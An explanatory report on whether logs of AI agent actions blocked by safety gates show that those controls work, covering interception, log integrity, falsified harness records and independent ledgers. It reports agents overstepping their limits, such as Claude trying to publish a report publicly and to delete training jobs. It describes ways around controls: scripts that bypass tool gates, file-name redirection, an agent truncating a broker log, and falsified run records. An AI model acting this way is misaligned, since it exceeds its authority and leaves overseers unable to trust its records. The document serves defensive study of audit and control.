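# Logged denials of AI agent actions as evidence that a safety control works

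## What a denial log is and what it is asked to prove

A denial log records the times a safety control stopped an AI agent from taking an action. Several commercial products now write these logs automatically, and their sellers offer the logs as evidence that the control works. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a list of blocked actions can show about the actions that were not blocked.

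An agent here is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example to send email, change files or cancel bookings. The model itself only produces text, so when it needs something done it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as an email's recipient, message and attachment. A surrounding program, the harness, receives the call, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as also writing the record of the run.

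Some tools will carry out any well-formed call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline-booking benchmark in which the tool would cancel a ticket at an agent's request even if the airline's rules made the ticket non-refundable. A gate sits between the call and the tool to prevent this. The paper defines it as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". If the gate rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent gets a message with the reason and may try something else.

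The gate's rules are its policy, which has a version number because it changes over time. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives the example of a rule that permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. Other gates use judgement instead of fixed rules. The AI company Anthropic puts a second model in front of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide whether an action goes beyond what the user authorised. With either kind of gate, a decision to block an action is a denial. A gate is one kind of control, which is any measure meant to prevent or detect a harmful action.

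### A document agent and its gate

The later arguments use an invented example. A firm's document agent reads and summarises client files, and emails documents to staff and outsiders. The firm's policy allows an email to an outside address only if a member of staff has already approved the recipient and every attached file. A gate checks each email request against this policy. In one quarter, it handles 200,000 requests and denies 400.

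Each request was either prohibited or permitted, and the gate either blocked it or allowed it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Gate blocks the request | Gate allows the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited request** | Correct denial | Missed violation |
| **Permitted request** | False denial | Correct pass |
| **Total for the quarter** | 400 | 199,600 |

The firm knows the totals at the bottom but not how either total divides between the two rows. The rows depend on what the firm's rules require, and the gate can get that wrong even when it works exactly as programmed. If someone mistypes an address in the list of approvals, the gate will refuse every proper email to the correct address.

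The denial log covers only blocked calls. A reviewer can sort these into correct and mistaken blocks by going through the entries. Reddy and colleagues did this for five gates in the airline benchmark, comparing each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. Of 320 blocks, 257 stopped something the correct solution also avoided and 63 stopped something it required. The errors were unevenly spread across the gates. A gate on cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, while a gate on baggage changes was right 2 times out of 42.

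Sorting the denials cannot fill in the right-hand column. Many gates also log the requests they allow, and *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls for a signed record of every decision. But a missed violation in such a record is one of 199,600 entries marked "allowed", and finding it requires information other than the gate's verdict.

Some violations fall outside the table because they never pass through the gate. The firm's gate checks only email, so it would not check an agent's attempt to put a client's file on a public web page. Agents do look for such routes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's gate covered that route and denied the attempt, but a gate on the email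 tool alone would have recorded nothing. A prohibited action that takes effect by such a route also counts as a missed violation.

### What can stand behind the firm's statement

Suppose a client asks about its files and the firm replies, "Our agent cannot send client files outside the firm." Strictly, the firm should add "without approval". It may have a lot of evidence for this claim, or none.

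Clients often have no evidence that an agent's safety controls work. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents hosted at MIT, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Users of somebody else's agent usually can't see whether a safety check runs at all, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) treats false advertising of such checks as a threat in its own right. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, calls an assurance claim without evidence "merely a promise".

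The firm could instead show the gate's configuration, meaning the text of the policy, its version, and the setting that sends email requests through the gate. A reader can use it to work out whether the rules, if applied, would forbid the emails in question, and can do the same for requests that nobody has made yet. But the configuration doesn't show whether the rules were applied. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) works through a similar constructed case, in which an auditor wants to know whether a firm's document agent kept to the approval policy in March and at first has only the list of tools and the configured approval step. Zhao calls the question "undecidable" at that stage, because a configuration doesn't record transmissions.

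A real instance came to light in early 2026, involving a bug in Microsoft's assistant Copilot Chat. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the assistant had been summarising emails marked confidential even though sensitivity labels and data loss prevention policies were in place. Microsoft blamed a code issue affecting the sent and draft folders, according to its advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Someone who had inspected only the labels and policies would presumably have found nothing wrong with them.

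The denial log has 400 entries, each with a time, a request and a refusal. Koch lists logs of denied actions among the evidence for this general type of rule, which lets an agent reach only the systems its task needs.

Finally, the firm could run a seeded test, in which someone deliberately submits prohibited requests and counts how many the gate blocks. Because the tester knows how many prohibited requests went in, they can calculate the catch rate, the share of attempted prohibited actions that the control blocked. Anthropic reports such a test of its own gate. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one routine permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times. Given the same commands, the gate blocked 937, or 89%, and missed 116. The catch rate might be quite different for subtler commands. Anthropic had also collected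 52 real cases earlier in which Claude had overstepped while trying to be helpful, and the gate missed 17% of those.

Proof that a safety check ran can't replace a test of how well it works. Jin and colleagues built a system that lets a developer prove cryptographically that a particular safety check processed a response, but they warn against treating this as proof of safety. One check in their experiments, a filter for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe items.

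A stronger form of backing does not necessarily include everything a weaker one provides. The configuration specifies how the gate should handle every request. The denial log shows the gate working on some requests but does not show everything the policy covers, so a firm with 400 denials still has to produce its policy if a client asks which emails are forbidden.

### The case for denial logs

Even so, a denial is a dated event, so a record of one can show things that a policy document cannot. For example, an entry might record that at 15:40 on 6 May the agent asked to send a client's draft contract to an address that nobody had approved, and the gate refused. If the entry is accurate, the gate was running at that time, the request reached it, and it applied a rule covering the case before the email left. The policy document supports none of these conclusions, since it would read the same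 if an engineer had disconnected the gate in April.

A disconnected gate produces no denials. A crashed gate also produces none if, like the gates Reddy and colleagues built, it lets calls through whenever its own code fails. hoop.dev, which sells an access gateway for agents, says much the same of its own product in *Compliance Evidence for AI Agents*, where it states that without the gateway there is no evidence. So 400 denials spread across thirteen weeks rule out the possibility that the firm bought a gate, wrote a policy and never switched the gate on, or that it ran the gate for the first week and left it off for the rest. This is a considerable improvement for a client who otherwise has only the firm's word.

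Denials are also useful because they record what an agent tried during real work, rather than what a test designer guessed it would get wrong. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors. A test designer might not have thought of these commands, which the gate flagged before they ran.

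Some experimental evidence also suggests that denials prevent real errors. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, first without gates and then with four. Successful runs rose from 74 to 105 out of 250. Of the 31 extra successes, 25 fell on the 26 tasks where a gate had blocked something, and the change on the remaining tasks was small enough to be due to chance. This is the pattern one would expect if blocking a bad action at the right moment does some good. The firm couldn't repeat this comparison on its own email traffic, which lacks the known right answers that a benchmark has.

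Companies that sell gates claim more than this. In *Why Access Guardrails matter for AI audit evidence AI control attestation*, hoop.dev asserts that its guardrails ensure no command can perform an unsafe action and turn potential incidents into "logged denials, complete with audit evidence". Splunk, which makes monitoring software, offers a log of every decision on its product page *Runtime AI guardrails* as a record that the customer "can hand over".

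Anthropic draws the most direct inference from denials to effectiveness. Its announcement reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the business-software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure comes from an analysis by Gusto's own team, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). These pages are a useful record of what people take denial logs to prove, but the 10% is weak evidence that the gate works. Neither Anthropic page reports how many of Gusto's denials were correct, so readers can't tell whether the gate was stopping harmful actions or blocking legitimate ones. The announcement also reports a test of the same gate with 1,053 dangerous commands, which is much better evidence.

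All such uses are open to doubt because a denial log lists the gate's successes, mixed with some false denials, and leaves out its failures. The firm's 400 entries could come from a gate that caught every prohibited email or from one that caught a small fraction of them, and the log might look the same in both cases. Other records may not show the failures either. In the airline benchmark, 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error, so an operator reviewing the run would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic found its 52 real cases of overstepping because employees had refused the action themselves or because somebody flagged it afterwards. A prohibited email that the firm's gate misses looks like any other, and the firm may first hear of it from the recipient.

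## How a blocked action is recorded

The log entry for the draft contract, at 15:40 on 6 May, comes from a process that usually takes milliseconds. The agent makes a request, software intercepts it, and the gate checks it against the policy, reaches a decision, enforces it, writes a record and replies to the agent. A fault at any of these steps changes what the log contains, and several such faults leave a log that looks normal.

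### From request to reply

The request normally comes as a call to the email tool, but an agent can also write and run a short script that sends the email. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) points out that a gate on tool calls would then receive only the command that launched the script. The firm's gate checks only calls to the email tool, so its log would have no record of the email.

A control has to intercept an action before the tool runs. In Claude Code, operators can attach a hook, which is their own code that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call. According to Anthropic's hook documentation, these hooks cover every tool call except those that end the conversation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that controls placed around the running process, which it classifies as "execution confinement", can cover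 routes that checks on tool calls may miss. Gao and colleagues put their gate on the outgoing network connection, which messages from both a script and the email tool have to pass through. When interception fails, the log has no entry for the request, so it looks the same as if no request had been made.

Next the gate compares the request with the policy. It may check only a name, when the effect of the action depends on what the name refers to. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces this problem through a series of real exploits against coding agents. Suppose an agent asks to read a file called config.txt, which is a link to the file where a project keeps its passwords. A gate that checks only the name will allow this and log a harmless read. Commey's gate, which the paper calls a broker, first works out which file the computer would open, then applies the policy to that file. The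 firm has the same problem if a member of staff approves a contract on Monday and somebody saves a different document under the same file name on Tuesday, because the log would still show an approved attachment.

The decision is usually "allow" or "block", but some gates have more options. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six, including pausing a request, escalating it to a person and rewriting it. A log with only two possible values has to record each of these as one or the other. If a gate replaces a client's account number with a placeholder and then sends the email, the entry may well read "allowed", and a reader would not learn that the original request was prohibited.

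A gate can also crash while deciding. If it then lets calls through, as Reddy and colleagues' gates do, it is said to fail open, and the denial log shows nothing unusual. Tallam requires gates to fail closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every component responsible for it confirms that it may. This is safer, but it can fill the log with denials that have little to do with the agent. If the firm's list of approvals went offline for an hour, the gate would deny every outside email in that hour, including the proper ones. Gao and colleagues give requests with a missing fact a separate label, "defer". The gate still holds them back, but a reader can tell them apart from requests that broke a rule.

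A decision to block has no effect until software acts on it. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that acts on such decisions in two ways. One part writes constraints into the model's instructions and relies on the model to comply, and another part rejects the tool call so that the tool never runs. With only the first part, a firm's log could show that an email was denied at 15:40 while its mail server shows that the same email was delivered at 15:41.

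Commey's broker writes one entry before an allowed operation runs and another afterwards with the result. For a denied request, it writes a single entry with the decision. If the broker can't write the first entry for an allowed operation, it doesn't run the operation, so no allowed action should go ahead unrecorded. This rule doesn't protect the records of denials in the same way, because a denied request has no operation to hold back. A gate with a full disk could presumably keep blocking emails correctly without recording the denials.

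Finally, the agent learns of the refusal and may try again. *APort Vault* (2026) tested agents that make payments, and at one level of the test the gate denied every payment. The 4,960 runs at that level produced 9,385 denied calls, so counting calls gives almost twice as many denials as counting runs. Trying again is often the right thing to do. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs that included a denial, and in 108 of 131 such retail runs. The largest group of denied calls came from agents that had skipped a check or failed to get the customer's confirmation, which an agent can correct. A denial followed by success can also mean that the agent found a way around the rule, and a reader can tell which happened only if the log links the two requests.

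### The reference monitor

The computer security standard for this kind of component dates from 1972, when a study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The study required it to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Any program allowed to skip the check counts as part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.

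A denial record bears mainly on whether the gate is always invoked. Each entry shows that one request reached the gate, but no number of entries can show that every request did. In one experiment, Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against two versions of the same system. In the first, the agent could reach files, programs and the network only through the broker. The second used the same broker but didn't confine the agent's own process. On the 64 attacks that went through the broker, the two versions had identical totals in every category. The other ten attacks went around it. The confined version stopped all ten and the unconfined version stopped none, and in one of those ten the agent cut entries off the end of the broker's log. A gate may therefore produce much the same denials whether or not the agent can avoid it.

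A correct denial is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the control. It suggests that nobody had disabled that particular rule at that moment, but somebody could have weakened another rule. A log also doesn't show whether the gate is small enough to verify. Commey's trusted code is only 3,164 lines long, yet building the attacks and reviewing the code turned up eight flaws. In one, after a reviewer approved reading a test certificate, the agent redirected the file name to the password file and used the same approval. Seven of the eight let through something the policy should have stopped, so a reader of the denials would have been unlikely to notice them.

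### What a record needs to contain

*ToolContractGate* (2026) includes a denial captured from a working gate. An agent with permission to use a monitoring tool had asked for a tool that reads secrets from a vault. The audit line contains a class ("sensitive"), a decision ("deny") and a reason ("tool_mismatch"). A separate diagnostic line lists the two tools, and the reply to the caller includes an identifier for tracing the request. The audit line alone shows that the gate refused a sensitive request for the wrong tool, but not who made the request, when, or under which version of the rules. The paper presents the output as a diagnostic example and doesn't claim that it is durable audit storage.

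A fuller record of the firm's denial might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | What a reader can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Document agent 2.4, working for M. Ortega | Finding whose task led to the request |
| Action and arguments | Send email to hale@example.net; attachment "draft contract", content hash 7c1e…b2 | Checking whether the policy prohibited it |
| Policy version | External email policy, version 12 | Finding the rules in force that day |
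| Deciding rule | Recipient not on the list of approvals | Checking the gate's reasoning |
| Decision | Denied before sending | Separating a block from a warning or a delay |
| Time | 6 May, 15:40:05 | Matching the entry with other records |
| Identifiers | Request 8841, first attempt in task 310 | Connecting the denial with later attempts |
| Effect | None; no delivery on the mail server for request 8841 | Confirming that the block held |

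The content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A reader can use it to tell whether the attachment was the document staff approved or another with the same name.

The arguments often determine whether an action is harmful. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run. Most values are routine, but zero shuts the service down. Yet logs can easily omit the arguments. Zhao found that the minimum audit fields in a draft standard on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) cover the action requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log could meet this minimum with 400 entries that each contain only "send email, denied", a name and a time.

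Commey's broker log comes closer to matching the table. Each record has a sequence number, the request's identifier and sender, the decision and its reason, a summary of what the request would really have done, a hash of the parameters, and whether the operation ran. The hash lets a reader confirm that a copy of the request is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the request from it, which is useful if the log shouldn't contain client data. Commey's list doesn't include a policy version. Without one, a reader who thinks a denial was mistaken can't easily find out whether the gate misapplied the rule or the rule has changed since.

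Nian and colleagues state as a formal result that a log can yield a verdict of "comply" or "violate" only if its record of the relevant steps includes every field needed to judge whether an agent complied with a policy. If one of those fields is missing from all the relevant steps, the verdict is "undecidable", however many events the log contains.

The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from the meaning of "needed." It also has to be applied with care. If the firm's log omitted the attachments, a reviewer could still confirm a denial whenever the recipient was unapproved, since that alone breaks the policy. When the recipient was approved, the reviewer could not tell whether the gate had stopped an unapproved file or an email that complied with the policy. The reviewer could therefore confirm many of the correct denials but could not identify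 the false ones.

A log can also record every field of each action and still lose the connection between actions. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions, but it doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent then reworded the email and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without that history, an auditor can't tell whether the final email was an ordinary one or a retry designed to get past the policy. The approver may not have known either, if nobody mentioned the first version.

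The added delay is a weak reason to leave this out. Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call and writes a signed record with the tool's name, the full arguments and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce its next output. Aegis is a fairly simple gate, though, and one that consults a second model or waits for a person would take far longer.

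### Why logs of actions lose denials

Many systems log an action only when it happens, so a blocked action leaves no entry. The firm's mail server, for instance, would list every email the agent sent in May but not the one the gate stopped.

Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, proposes recording the decision instead of the action, since a gate makes a decision whether or not an action follows. The document is an Internet-Draft from August 2026, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months. It would require a gate to sign a record of every decision and to protect records of denials as carefully as those of approvals. B writes that denials are "the records most often needed and least often retained". This is plausible, but the draft gives no figures to support it. According to the IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence*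 (2026), an earlier draft on agent authorisation lists the decision among the things to log but defines no signed record of it. B offers *Signed Decision Records* as input to another early proposal, Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), and neither has formal standing at the IETF.

B's most useful requirement is that each record state whether the component that made the decision also enforced it. If it did, and the action had no other route, a denial means that the action didn't take place. If another system could ignore the decision, the denial shows only what the gate recommended. The draft also requires a record when a request enters a waiting state, so an email still awaiting approval after a week still appears in the log. But it acknowledges that these records cover only systems that request permission, so an agent that bypasses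 the gate leaves no such record.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that opens a file on each significant action before it runs and must close that file with evidence. If the action ran, the evidence is an execution proof. If a gate blocked the action or the agent abandoned it, the evidence is what Wang calls a non-execution proof, which contains the decision, the policy behind it and any approvals. An auditor who finds a file that was never closed knows that something is missing, whereas in an ordinary log a blocked action and a lost record look the same.

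The evidence shows that the system decided to block the action and recorded no execution, so "proof" is a strong word for it. Its value depends on how much the system could observe. Wang acknowledges this and labels each action by how enforceable the control was, from cases where the gate could stop the action before it had any effect to cases where the system only imported a report afterwards. In Wang's test of 96 recorded actions, some of which came from systems of the second kind, only about 52% of the expected receipts from the agents' software were present.

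Gao and colleagues set a stricter test for saying that something didn't happen. Their system accepts the absence of an effect only if a separate monitor covered the relevant channel for the whole run and then closed its record properly. Otherwise the system returns "unknown". The last row of the sample record needs this kind of evidence. The firm's gate can record that it blocked request 8841, but the mail server's records would be better evidence that no email left.

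### Which control made the block

An agent usually runs behind several controls, so a logged denial may come from a control other than the one under evaluation. The clearest figures come from Gao and colleagues, who studied skills, packages of instructions and scripts that third parties write for agents. Some skills are malicious and tell the agent to send private files elsewhere. A basic control called the host grant limited every task to a fixed set of destinations. The researchers wanted to test an additional control, a "ticket" that set narrower rules for each task on who may receive data, what it may contain and how much the agent may send.

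With both controls running, the gate refused 1,473 requests. Of these, 798 were for destinations outside the host grant, so the gate would have refused them even without the tickets. The ticket rules caused the other 675 refusals. In 395 of those cases the content was wrong for the task, in 206 the host allowed the destination but the task didn't need it, in 73 the agent had exceeded the permitted amount, and in one the gate couldn't read the content. Attributing all 1,473 refusals to the tickets would more than double their apparent contribution.

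The gate's own log would not have prevented this mistake, because it recorded the same reason whether the host had never allowed a destination or only the ticket had ruled it out. The researchers had to work out afterwards whether the host grant alone would have produced each refusal, which they could do because they had kept the rules and the full requests. Even the 675 includes requests made while running harmless skills, so it is not a count of attacks stopped. A direct comparison is better evidence of what the tickets added. With a fixed list of destinations alone, 75% of attempted attacks got through, and with the tickets none did.

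*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate that puts every request through six checks in a fixed order, from a test of the request's format to a set of rules specific to the deployment. If such a gate stops at the first failure, the early checks will be credited with denials that the later ones might also have made, and changing the order would change each check's count. A log that names the deciding rule at least shows which check made each denial. For example, at the lower levels of the payment test in *APort Vault*, 148 of 187 denied calls failed because the recipient wasn't on a list of permitted payees.

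People block actions too. Claude Code's logs record the source of each decision, and Anthropic's documentation lists separate values for a configured rule, a hook, a user who rejected the request and a user who aborted it. Counting every rejection as a denial by the gate would credit the software with decisions that users made. If the firm's gate referred a doubtful email to a member of staff who then rejected it, the referral was useful, but the block depended on that person paying attention.

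The model may also decline by itself. For example, a client's file might contain a hidden instruction to forward the file to a stranger, and the agent might notice this, ignore it and mention it in the summary. The gate then receives no email request, so it has no denial to record. To track such cases, the firm has to take them from the harness's record of the conversation and count them separately, because they would look the same if the gate were switched off and so are evidence about the model.

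## Whether the log is true and complete

The entry for the draft contract is useful evidence only if the agent made that request and the gate refused it. The 400 entries describe the quarter fairly only if nobody has added any and none are missing. A client usually has to take this on trust, since the firm that runs the agent also keeps the log.

Security engineers have good tools for protecting a log's integrity, which means that stored records haven't changed since they were written. These tools help much less with completeness, which means that every relevant event has a record, and they do nothing about entries that were false from the start. These limits matter because, as Zhao notes, firms often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails.

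### Chains, signatures and checkpoints

The basic tool is a hash chain. Each time the gate writes an entry, it includes the hash of the previous entry and then hashes the whole new entry. Entry 151 therefore contains the hash of entry 150, which depends on every entry before it. If someone later changes entry 150, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 151, and a program that recomputes the hashes reports the mismatch.

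Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can hide a change to entry 150 by recomputing every hash after it. A digital signature makes that harder, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the new entries, but the firm normally holds the key to its own log. Somebody else has to keep a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries so far, to stop the firm from rewriting its history. If the firm sends its client a checkpoint every Friday, any later version of the log has to reproduce the hash in each checkpoint.

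*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes an early way to detect tampering with logs on a machine that an attacker might capture. Each entry has a tag that only someone with the current secret key can compute. The machine then runs the key through a one-way function to get the next key, and discards the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine on Thursday finds Thursday's key but can't work backwards to Wednesday's, and so can't alter Wednesday's entries without detection. The method doesn't protect entries made after the capture. Kelsey later wrote in a mailing-list message, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

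Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treated the logger as untrusted and had auditors challenge it. An auditor can demand proof that a particular entry is still in the log, and proof that today's log extends the one the auditor saw last month. To keep the proofs short, they arranged the hashes in a tree. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single hash at the top depends on every entry. A proof for one entry needs only the hashes along its branch, roughly 18 of them for a log of 200,000 decisions. These proofs expose a logger that edits or deletes an entry after an auditor has obtained a hash covering it, but they can't reveal an event that was never logged.

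Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested a chained log on a working gate for two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Changing the decision or the hash in a stored entry broke the chain. Deleting the newest entries did not break it, because the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, makes the same point and lets its verifier compare the log with a hash and an entry count kept elsewhere.

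Zhou then tested what a checkpoint adds, using a log of 600 entries with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. When Zhou cut the log to its first 350 entries, the log's own check still passed, but anyone holding the checkpoint could tell that entries were missing. When Zhou cut the log to 550 instead, neither check revealed it, because the missing entries all came after the checkpoint. A firm that sends a checkpoint every Friday could therefore erase an embarrassing run of denials from Thursday without detection, as long as it did so before sending Friday's hash. Zhou's software prepares checkpoints but doesn't send them to anyone, so a firm that installs it has no outside protection until it arranges for an outside party to receive them.

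A permanent log chain doesn't have to keep client data permanently. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gate whose chain covers each decision and a hash of the content, so the chain still verifies if the operator later erases the content. An auditor could then confirm that a denial was logged but could not judge whether it was correct.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a chained and externally anchored log for agents, and lists completeness as a non-goal. The design guarantees the integrity of the events its recorder receives, but not that the recorder receives every event.

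### Valid seals on false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding assistant, and altered the harness so that it recorded its runs falsely. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, in which the agent reported re-running the tests and finding that they all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes over the false text.

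Records also lose content when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, or adds an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and requests another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the saved records of 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 had arrived in a batch, 14 had an unacceptable argument, and two remain unexplained.

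Except for the two unexplained calls, these are effectively denials missing from the log. SWE-agent blocked actions that the model had requested, although it was enforcing a message format rather than a safety policy. The next message sent to the model reported each refusal. A person counting refused calls from the saved records would have missed at least 35, and nothing in those records shows that any are missing.

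Zhou found a different weakness in signed receipts, which are certificates for single decisions that refer back to the log. Zhou used a valid key to sign five receipts that each disagreed with the log entry on one point: the decision, the tool, the reason, the rule or the time. The verifier accepted all five until Zhou added code to compare those fields. Another fault occurred before signing, in the software that prepared Codex's requests for the gate. It joined a command's arguments with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" and one with the two arguments "a" and "b" produced the same record and the same hash. No later check can recover which one the agent asked for. Zhou demonstrated this with made-up inputs and didn't show that an agent could exploit it.

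Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the same software, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. Language models read the code, and models from two companies agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. The study's human reviewers didn't recheck this property, and the researchers had to leave out Claude Code because its source isn't public. The result is therefore good evidence about the versions examined but weaker evidence about commercial products in general.

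### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reader can spot a false record from its contents. They collected records from five harnesses working through fourteen coding tasks, copied 115 of the records, and removed, altered or inserted one message in each copy. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then judged the originals and the copies, one at a time.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
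|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most of the alterations but also rejected two in five genuine records. Claude raised few false alarms but missed half the alterations. The changes were deliberately subtle, so crude tampering would presumably be easier to find.

The same models correctly identified the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But when they had to label their evidence as either corroborated or just the agent's own words, all three overstated the corroborated share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model to review a denial log might therefore get an accurate summary along with unjustified confidence that the log is true.

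Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so neither model could tell the two kinds apart. Claude did flag all 14 records with the invented test report, which described a test run although the record contained no test output.

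### A second writer

Much better results came from comparing the harness's record with one it hadn't written. Ideally, a party outside the control of whoever runs the agent would keep that second record. Dai and colleagues instead used a ledger written by software that the harness didn't control, but the operator still ran that software, and they assumed that the operator was honest. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and a monitor on the computer recorded every program that started and every file that changed. A harness can't avoid either one. Simple matching rules then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger counted as an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record counted as an invention or a change.

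The comparison found every falsehood in the 28 falsified aider runs. An intermediate test on 115 altered records found 109 of the alterations, but its false-alarm rate is hard to interpret. With only the exemptions named in advance, the test flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records, mostly because of a harmless quirk in how runs end. The researchers reduced the false alarms to one by adding exemptions after seeing some of the records.

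They therefore ran 84 more runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, and set every rule before any of the records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It did flag omissions in 15 of those 84, but these were calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. On the researchers' other two harnesses, it detected 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms for invented or changed text.

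They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert falsehoods that the comparison would miss. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine passage succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the words had occurred at some point, while none of the 65 attempts with newly written text did. A one-line fix stopped every attempt in the second round, but it also flagged some genuine records as false, including 2 of 21 from one harness.

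A harness can also give the model false information, which the ledger then records as part of the traffic. The researchers built a harness that reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the record. Tests failed in 11 of 14 runs. The monitor on the computer exposed the false reports in all 11, because it had recorded the exit codes that signalled the failures to the operating system.

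If the firm runs the proxy, it could rewrite the ledger. However, the model's provider keeps its own copies of the calls, and all 708 copies from the 84 runs matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The ledger also misses some data, such as a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model, so the monitor has only the exit code for it. All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and none involved a safety gate.

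The proxy added only about a millisecond per model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, and the researchers put the necessary part of that at 1.08 times.

### What a silent log leaves open

Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that a firm's own log cannot replace an outside record, however carefully the log is kept. The proof concerns claims that every action in some group met a policy, for example that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had prior approval. Zhao calls a claim auditable if, unlike "our agent is safe," it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

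A check on such a claim can reach one of three verdicts. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one action in the group broke the policy. It is "supported" if evidence shows that the records captured every action in the group and that each action complied. In all other cases it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that was missing.

In Zhao's model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes its own records, which may omit actions it took but never include ones it didn't take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. Zhao defines a "world" as any full history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when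 the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose two worlds leave the same records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. Zhao's lemma is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" where it is true, which leaves only "undecidable".

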